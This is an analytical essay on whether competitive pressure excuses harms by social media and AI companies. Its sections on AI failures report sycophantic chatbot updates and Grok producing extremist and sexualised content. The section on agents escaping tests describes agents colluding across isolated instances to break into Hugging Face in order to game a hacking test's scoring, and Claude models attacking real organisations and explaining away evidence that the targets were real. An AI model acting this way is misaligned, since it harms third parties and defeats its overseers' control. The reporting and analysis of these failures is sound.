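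Jurors in Los Angeles saw a document saying that to "win big with teens", Meta had to "bring them in as tweens", and another showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Instagram's minimum age is 13. Staff were clearly thinking about rivals, which fits the view that competition drives the harm, but Meta was better than those rivals at retaining children it had promised to exclude. Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He also testified that people wouldn't keep using a product that made them feel bad, but the study of students suggests that many would.

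Meta isn't the only company with embarrassing internal documents. According to documents quoted in Kentucky's suit against TikTok, a prompt shown after 60 minutes cut teenagers' average use only from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, and the company judged the prompt partly by whether it improved public trust. TikTok said the state had cherry-picked quotations and used outdated documents. Lawyers do choose the worst passages. Haugen's leak also exposed Meta's files earlier and more fully than its rivals' files, much as the Vioxx lawsuits exposed Merck's.

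### Similar designs, different decisions

Meta's rivals largely use the same mix of video formats, recommendation software and notifications, according to Platformer. On the spread test, that points to a shared cause. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the harm "an industry-wide problem", although he had sued Meta in particular.

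The companies still made different decisions about safety. In January 2021 TikTok made the accounts of users aged 13 to 15 private by default, six months before Instagram did so for new users under 16. TikTok passed a billion monthly users that September, so the change didn't stop it from growing. But TikTok had less to lose than Instagram, because making teenagers' accounts private does less harm to an app that shows people videos by strangers than to one that depends on friends finding each other.

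ByteDance also runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In September 2021, shortly after the Chinese government limited children to about three hours of online games a week, Douyin limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and shut them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. ByteDance did nothing like this for American children at the time. The same company ran both apps, so its character can't explain the difference, and government pressure probably does. Since ByteDance built these limits for Douyin, it could also have built them for American children, but it chose not to.

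### How Section 230 protected every platform

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Meta.

Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect careful companies. In 1991 a court had found the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it hadn't reviewed. Four years later, another court held its rival Prodigy responsible for users' posts because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company that tried to remove bad posts was therefore worse off than one that didn't. Section 230 ended that disadvantage, but it also removed much of the legal risk of carelessness for every platform.

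In the two-company game, the law keeps L, the cost of an accident to each company, low. This is a structural cause that does not depend on how fast rivals move. Under the law, judges often dismissed cases before the companies had to hand over their files, so evidence about individual companies also stayed hidden.

To get around Section 230, lawyers have had to focus on what the company itself did. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after a car crash killed their sons. Their complaint was about the filter rather than anything a user had posted. The youth cases make the same kind of claim about endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and families suing AI companies over chatbots have since made similar arguments. This strategy favours blaming individual companies in court, because lawyers have to prove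 that a particular company designed something badly or misled people, even if they believe the whole industry is at fault.

### What the juries decided

The first such youth case to reach a jury verdict was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, whom the court called Kaley or KGM, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and was 20 at the trial. She said the apps had contributed to her depression and distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google contested her claims, pointing to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never listed social media as a factor.

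The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design had caused her distress. They didn't have to find that the apps had created her problems. In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), they found both companies negligent by a vote of 10 to 2, as Daily Journal reported. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. Both companies said they would appeal. Google's spokesman called YouTube a "responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site".

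The two shares add up to the whole award, so they don't show how much of Kaley's suffering came from competition or from her home. The award was also tiny for companies of this size, with Meta's $4.2 million equal to about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. But if each of the other 2,000 or so lawsuits led to the same total award, the sum would be around $12 billion.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, in a case about child predators. The jury was judging Meta's own statements, which are hard to blame on a rival.

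All four companies then settled the first federal case brought by a school district before it reached trial, according to Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies. NE Herald, citing Bloomberg, reported that Meta paid the Kentucky district $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each and YouTube just over $2 million. Snap is far smaller than TikTok but paid the same, so these sums are a poor guide to each company's share of the harm. The amounts probably depend at least as much on how badly each company wanted to avoid a trial.

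### A settlement that depends on rivals

On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of designing features that drove compulsive use by children, hiding the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reports that a week later, Instagram's head faced questions about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. Meta settled the next day.

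JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a deal worth up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion with Texas. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and schools can still sue. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

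Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default and block cosmetic surgery filters for them. It had tested hiding likes years earlier and made this optional in 2021. Meta accepted both terms regardless of what its rivals do, which suggests that it could have adopted them earlier despite competition. But the threat of a large verdict had grown. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought this very unlikely.

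Other terms depend on what Meta's rivals do. Meta (2026) said that about $5.3 billion of the money would reach the states only if YouTube and TikTok adopted a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and paid matching sums. If they do, Meta will also extend its own night-time block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and cut its daily limit to one hour per app, so a teenager who uses both Facebook and Instagram could still spend two hours a day on them.

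Meta defends the condition by arguing that teenagers who run out of time on one app move to another. An experiment on a proposed American ban of TikTok gives this some support. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok at once than if only they left. A limit on all of Instagram's teenagers might therefore help its rivals more than one teenager's departure would suggest. But a two-hour limit is much milder than a ban, and Meta agreed to that limit without waiting for anyone else.

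The condition also gives state officials a reason to go after Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the condition a bounty and says she has found no precedent for it. AEI lists the complaint that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company used a lawsuit to write rules for its whole industry. A company that sincerely wanted common rules and one that wanted to burden its rivals could both have asked for these terms, so the terms can't show which Meta wanted.

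TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, in an agreement whose wording is sometimes identical to Meta's. Keller reports that Alabama gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama sued to protect its own children, but it now has a financial interest in other states accepting TikTok's terms.

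## What do the AI failures of 2024 to 2026 show?

Court cases have made public far fewer internal documents from AI companies than from Merck or Meta, so outsiders have to judge recent AI failures mostly from the companies' own accounts, reporters' sources and a few outside investigations. OpenAI may look worse than its rivals partly because it has published unusually detailed accounts of some of its own failures.

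### A launch the day before Google's

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's staff had only one week to test whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days with no time to double-check their work.

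OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. Its published assessment rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuading people and a low risk for the other dangers it tested, and its rules allowed the release of models rated medium. On that account, OpenAI finished the tests it required of itself, but some of the people doing them thought the work was rushed, so GPT-4o is a borderline case of a rushed release.

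The change-over-time test gives some support to the structural account. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the current race. Some testers had only days with newer models, and people involved blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Competition and automation would both shorten testing, so it would be more useful to compare how many dangers the testers checked in each period, but nobody outside the company has those figures. Google was also hurrying. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later.

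The timing of the launch makes it likely that Google influenced it. But unlike Alder's pharmacies, ChatGPT's users don't sign multi-year contracts, so OpenAI would probably have lost only some publicity by launching a day later. It could have got that publicity by announcing the model on 13 May and releasing it after another few weeks of tests. It did something similar with a new voice feature, which it demonstrated that day before releasing it and postponed in June, partly to improve the model's ability to refuse certain requests.

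OpenAI did write its rivals into its rules a year later. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. This shows that the people who decided on releases had competitors in mind. But the framework also lets OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, so they still decide whether to release a model.

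### The update that agreed with everyone

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. ChatGPT praised bad ideas, confirmed people's doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout, and published two explanations within a week.

OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the ratings weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. It decided to trust the users over the testers, which it later called "the wrong call".

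OpenAI published a record of a warning that it overrode, which companies rarely do. The warning was vague, which partly excuses the company. But OpenAI said it overrode the warning because users liked the update, not because a rival was about to launch. ChatGPT was already on sale and worked without the update, so a delay would have done OpenAI little harm. An ordinarily careful company would probably have asked the testers what felt wrong, so the replacement test points to OpenAI rather than the race.

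Flattery is also a market-wide problem. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that participants trusted the flattering answers more. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Market pressure can therefore explain why most chatbots flatter people a little, but not why OpenAI released an extremely flattering version that its testers had doubts about.

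### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about it. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before Google's new Gemini, and that its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around the chatbot's safeguards, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

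Companies usually cite competition as an excuse, but the Raines cite it as a motive. In their view, if OpenAI hurried to beat Google, it chose sales over a child's safety. The same hurry can be seen as an excuse or a motive, depending on whether one thinks OpenAI could have waited.

Even if every allegation of haste is true, it doesn't follow that the haste caused the death. The tests that reporters described covered catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Alder skipped the tests that would have found its fault, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. More time before the launch would have helped only if the testers had spent it testing long conversations with vulnerable people.

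OpenAI had almost 11 months between the launch and Adam's death to find and repair the weakness, just as Ford had years to change the Pinto after rushing it to market. The longer the weakness remained, the less the race to launch first in May explains the failure. The flattering update played no part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after Adam died.

Other chatbot companies have faced similar accusations. A Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company agreed to a settlement in January 2026. But companies differ in how cautious their chatbots are. Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times, and Gemini gave direct answers far less often than the others. So Google could sell a more guarded chatbot and stay in the race. However, refusing to answer may keep people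 from help, and single questions reveal little about months of conversation.

### Grok and its rivals

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on his social network, X. In May 2025 it started telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said an update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users for 16 hours. On 9 July xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, without a safety report, which it published in August.

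Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first limited image-making to paying users. In mid-January, with regulators in several countries investigating, X said it would stop Grok from editing images to put real people in revealing clothes.

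The spread test points strongly to xAI. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how well six chatbots countered antisemitic and extremist material and gave Claude 80 points out of 100 and Grok 21. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were also using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, but neither OpenAI nor Google let this happen in public on anything like Grok's scale. Google had also shown that a company can switch off a faulty feature while it competes. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people after it drew historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, with the wrong ethnicity. It kept the feature off for about six months, though the fault was far less harmful than Grok's.

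xAI was founded in 2023 and, like Uber, was behind its rivals, which may explain some of its haste. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that for most of 2025 only two or three people at xAI had worked on safety, while Musk pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. The market hardly punished the company, either. Six days after the Hitler posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same maximum that it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the two-company game this would be a low L, which is a structural fact. But the other three companies were looking at the same low L and didn't behave like xAI.

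### Agents that got out of their tests

AI agents carry out tasks on their own over many steps. Companies test how well an agent can hack by having it attack dummy targets in a closed environment, without the safeguards that would make a public version refuse. In 2026 several companies discovered that agents had escaped such tests and broken into real organisations. These were rushed releases only in a looser sense, since nobody had released a product. The companies ran dangerous systems before their containment was good enough.

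The largest case was at OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for a way to cheat on a hacking test. The best outside investigation of the incident so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research. It describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and instead of giving up they worked together to look for a general way to fool the scoring.

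OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains several admissions that bear on the company's own responsibility:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests.
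- OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many agents in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group.

All of these failures could have happened without competition. Passing on a warning from May would have taken almost no effort, and it is hard to see how Google or Anthropic could have prevented it. Competition is a slightly more plausible cause of the missing monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses, so a company short of computing power might cut back on monitoring because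 it is racing. But OpenAI had decided that training and internal coding were the riskiest work, so it may simply have misjudged where the danger was.

METR's report can't settle which of these is right, because it is about the agents and not the managers. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and its own investigation process was outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they used free access to its models worth about $400,000. They also admitted that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting them in. The evidence about OpenAI's decisions therefore still comes mostly from OpenAI, though none of this makes the findings doubtful.

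After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations and urged other developers to do the same search. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched far more widely and found no others as serious. In September Anthropic said that an outside contractor had built all four tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was offline. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

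In July, Anthropic had called these cases closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. This quick first explanation was too favorable to the company's own model, and by September Anthropic had corrected it, concluding that Claude tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real. In a simulated rerun of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

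Google was last, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, that the model thought the websites were part of the test. The confirmation followed a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, the testing contractor, said it had told the companies concerned in late July.

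| | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents in one attack | Four incidents over seven runs, with one agent in each run | Three companies' systems |
| Who ran or built the test | OpenAI | A contractor | A contractor |
| Earlier warning | Staff saw similar behaviour in late May | Milder forms of the behaviour in earlier models | None that Google has described |
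| What the agents did on recognising a real target | Many continued, some refused | One stopped, one attacked a company it knew was real | Stopped |
| Public disclosure | 21 July, ten days after the attack began | 30 July and 9 September, with one case dating from January | 18 September, for incidents in May |
| Outside investigation | Six days on site, with dates set by OpenAI | Eight weeks agreed with METR, with the option to extend | None that Google has described |

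OpenAI stands out for the scale of its incident and the warning it missed, while Google stands out for its slow disclosure. OpenAI's ten days make its disclosure look better than it was. Hugging Face had already made the attack public on 16 July, and three days after OpenAI admitted its part, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had still given no date for a fuller account and that its president had avoided journalists' questions.

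### One race or one contractor?

When several companies fail in the same way within months, the cause may be the race or something else they share, such as a supplier. Irregular told Axios that the fault behind Google's incidents had also led to similar ones with other companies' models, and Sabin's report lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among those with breaches in Irregular's tests. One supplier's mistake can explain these failures, just as one supplier's airbags were behind many of the car recalls of 2014. It can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, which happened in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

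The companies also all removed safeguards in testing to find out how much a model could do. They train their models in similar ways, so the models have similar faults. The Decoder reports that METR had recorded dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

One incident involved an organisation outside the race. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models and has no product to launch. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The comparison isn't clean, because the model came from a company in the race, but an organisation with no rivals had also underestimated what an agent would do.

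Competition may still have played a part. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which is dull work that a company in a hurry may skip. This explanation is plausible, but no company has published emails or meeting minutes showing that anyone skipped the work because of competition. In any case, a careful company would have checked that a test was offline before telling its model that it was. Four well-funded developers seem not to have done this, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the failing, just as comparing early carmakers with each other would not have revealed that their cars should have had door locks.

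### The shelved model and the pauses

OpenAI's conduct after July is the main evidence against the idea that AI companies can't slow down. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as great cost. On 20 September another agent reached the internet from a training task that should have been offline. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

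In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it did too badly in safety tests, mainly on whether it kept to what users had authorised and reported honestly on what it had done. Several scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, though Fazl Barez of Oxford said that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since no one would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

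No law required any of this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI also stayed in the race, releasing a later version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A defender of OpenAI could still say that the company had this freedom only because of the scandal. In the two-company game, Alder does better by hurrying as long as an accident would cost it less than 300. Suppose the cost was 200 before a scandal, which then raised it to 400 by bringing angry lawmakers, lawsuits and nervous customers. Alder should hurry in June and wait in August, so its caution in August isn't evidence that waiting in June would have made sense for it. The scandal had also slowed a rival, so OpenAI would lose less ground by pausing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes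 model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic had paused outside security tests of unreleased models and moved 150 engineers to security.

This defence works better for long pauses than for quick precautions. Suppose a precaution halves the accident risk that a fast company adds, from 0.1 to 0.05, but takes a little time and so lowers the company's expected winnings by 2. The precaution is worth taking if the company would lose more than 40 in an accident, and Alder stood to lose 200 even before the scandal. Escalating the warning from May was surely a precaution of this kind, and monitoring one set of hacking tests probably was too.

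OpenAI had also delayed products before the scandal. It postponed its voice feature in 2024, and in July 2025 it held back an open-weight model to run more safety tests. It made these delays while competitors were close behind and nobody was suing it over Hugging Face, so it had some freedom all along, at least to delay individual products by a few weeks.

The evidence doesn't support much more than this. None of the completed pauses lasted longer than two weeks, and the shelved model had a successor within about two months, so companies that accepted these delays may still be unable to accept a year-long one. OpenAI also had a reason to be more careful after July apart from any change in its incentives, because it had learned that its agents were more dangerous than it thought. Its knowledge and its incentives changed at the same time, so the outside-shock test can't separate their effects.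 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests that how long the caution lasts will depend partly on market pressure.

### What former staff and reporters add

People who have left AI companies mostly blame their former bosses. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led its policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that a new OpenAI document favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 several more safety leaders had left, including the head of safety systems. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns.

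Such testimony is weak evidence of whether a company could have waited without losing too much business, because safety researchers know which tests were skipped but usually haven't seen the sales forecasts. Those who leave and speak out are also the ones who disagreed most. But silence from former staff isn't reassuring either. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after the news site Vox exposed it.

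The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to weigh such claims. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts, for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as members of the team involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can fire a troublesome employee for a real breach of confidentiality that it would have overlooked in someone else. If the three are right, OpenAI punished the kind of warning that it had failed to pass on in May, which would be the company's own failing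 whatever its rivals were doing.

*Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), an opinion column by John Thornhill in The Straits Times, notes that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say these companies don't take safety seriously enough. Each is criticising one employer, but the same complaint from all three is what we would expect if the race were causing the problem. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also asked staff at a comparable company under less pressure, because a few disappointed safety researchers there might say much the same.

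Press reports on commercial pressure have a different weakness. They tend to mix several pressures together. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely with each other and with China while racing to sell shares to the public. Competition from rivals and China affects every American developer, but a share sale is partly a company's own choice, as are the amounts it raises and promises to earn back. A manager who cuts a test to impress investors before a sale therefore can't blame that decision entirely on the race.

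The most useful evidence would be what OpenAI's managers wrote when they decided which tests to monitor, including whether anyone mentioned a competitor. California sued the company in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. If the case gets as far as the two sides exchanging documents, it may make OpenAI's files public, as the Vioxx lawsuits did with Merck's.

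## Does "if we slow down, others will not" excuse a company?

OpenAI's files may include minutes in which a manager argued that a precaution could be postponed because Google and Anthropic would not slow down. Those minutes would help explain the decision, but they wouldn't settle whether it was acceptable, because a manager can be right about what a rival would do and still act badly.

The *replacement excuse* is the defence "if we do not do it, someone else will". AI companies and their defenders usually give a fuller version, with three premises:

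- *Replacement*: if our company holds back, a rival will release much the same system at about the same time, so the harm will happen anyway.
- *Influence*: a careful company does more good inside the race than outside it, because it can do safety research on the best models and push its rivals towards better habits.
- *Permission*: a company may do something that adds no harm and does some good, even if everyone would be better off if nobody did it.

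If all three are true, a careful company may stay in the race, but that alone doesn't justify skipping any particular test. Alder could have kept its third month of testing and stayed in business, though it would have lost some contracts, so it would need a separate argument for launching early.

The three premises are also meant to justify staying in the race, which is a stronger claim than excusing it. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital is justified because speeding was the right thing to do, while a driver who speeds because he is having a seizure is only excused, because the speeding was bad but he couldn't help it. A company that admits its launch was wrong but says that waiting would have ruined it is offering an excuse, and outsiders can check that excuse by finding out how much choice the company had.

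### Would the harm really happen anyway?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He began with a scientist who took a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agreed that his country shouldn't sponsor the research, but pointed out, correctly, that somebody equally able would have taken the job. Glover worried that a hired assassin could make the same argument. He couldn't simply dismiss it, because he thought we should judge actions largely by their outcomes, and the outcome here seems to be the same whether or not the scientist takes the job.

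Glover answered this argument mostly by examining the outcome more closely. A scientist who refuses a job may lead a colleague to reconsider, and one who accepts makes the job look more respectable. There are at least two more reasons to doubt that the outcome would be the same if an AI company slowed down.

If a company slows down, a rival may make the sale without causing the same harm. If Alder had waited, the pharmacies would probably have bought Birch's assistant, but that assistant would have harmed the man on blood thinners only if it had the same fault.

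A company that says others will build the technology anyway may mean that they would build it six months later, and six months can be valuable. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of safety research, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. He was making a case for all companies to slow down together, but if a year is worth that much, the month or two that one company could add by itself is worth something too. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down also slows its rivals somewhat.

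A company may argue that its own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered this kind of argument with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people. In the first week, each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. In the second week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when many people together cause a harm, each has caused a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice by itself.

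A small share of a very large harm can still be large. Suppose a company's haste adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths. The painkiller Vioxx would have been a scandal if it had caused far fewer.

Finally, each company may be right that others would take its place only because the others believe the same thing. If five developers each keep going because the other four will, all five are right about their rivals, but together they are the only reason the harm would happen anyway. The fishermen in Friedenberg and Halpern's example are in the same position, and most people would still say that they emptied the lake.

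### Does a careful company do more good by staying in?

Sometimes a company that slows down would be replaced by a worse one. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a laboratory job working on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more eager man will take the job and push the research along faster. Anyone who looks only at outcomes will tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to add up, as if it made no difference that *he* would be the one working on the weapons.

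Anthropic's case for its own existence resembles the case for George taking the job, with the added claim that he might also improve the laboratory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and good practices attract staff, so rivals adopt them to compete. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

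There is some evidence for this besides his word. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. The order of events fits Anthropic's account, though the companies could all have been responding to the same worried governments.

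But a leading company also speeds up the race, as Amodei admits. He argues that a company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards if it is in front, though he says in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still have this effect, less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if Anthropic can run a race to the top on safety from second place, it's harder to see why it has to move so fast in the race to build more capable AI. He also thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, so copying them wouldn't save anyone.

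Whether a careful company's participation does more good than harm depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 20% without the company. Its example lowers that by 2 percentage points, but its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds 3. The chance of a disaster is then 21%, slightly higher than without the company, even though its safety work is excellent.

Using replacement and influence together raises a deeper problem, because replacement assumes that rivals won't change what they do when a company holds back, while influence assumes that they will when it sets an example. Both could be true if rivals copy good practices that do them little commercial harm but don't copy slowness, because it loses them customers. That is quite plausible for something like a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. But a company that relies on both premises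 has to explain which of its choices its rivals will copy, and why they would ignore the others. One of the Future of Life Institute's graders thought that rivals had followed Anthropic in lowering their standards when it weakened its promise to pause.

### What does competition permit?

Even if a company adds no harm by going ahead, it doesn't obviously follow that it may. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that competition allows companies to do things that would be unkind elsewhere, such as taking a rival's customers and watching it close, because everyone else benefits from lower prices and better products. But he thinks the permission extends only as far as the benefit, so a company shouldn't profit from market failures, for example by imposing costs on outsiders or exploiting what its customers can't know.

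A rushed AI release often harms both competitors and people outside the competition, as Alder's did. On Heath's view, "we were competing" is a good answer to Birch, which lost the contracts, but not to the patient.

Alder might reply that it can't afford to hold to this standard alone. Another of Heath's rules, that companies shouldn't oppose regulation meant to correct a market failure, answers part of that reply. A company undermines its own excuse if it says its rivals force it to hurry but also lobbies against a rule that would slow them all down.

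The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), though companies weren't her main concern. Her best-known example is clothes made in sweatshops. A court wouldn't hold a shopper liable for buying a cheap shirt, but she takes part in a system that predictably harms people. Young thought that blame is the wrong response to most participants, but that everyone who takes part has a forward-looking duty to join with others in changing the system. The duty is greater for those who have more power over the system, gain more from it, have a strong interest in changing it, or can easily act together.

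By these tests, the leading AI developers have about as heavy a duty as anyone could, because there are only a few of them, they gain a great deal and they largely set the pace. Young's view lets a company take part in a race without being guilty of the race only if the company works to change it, and a press release calling for regulation probably isn't enough.

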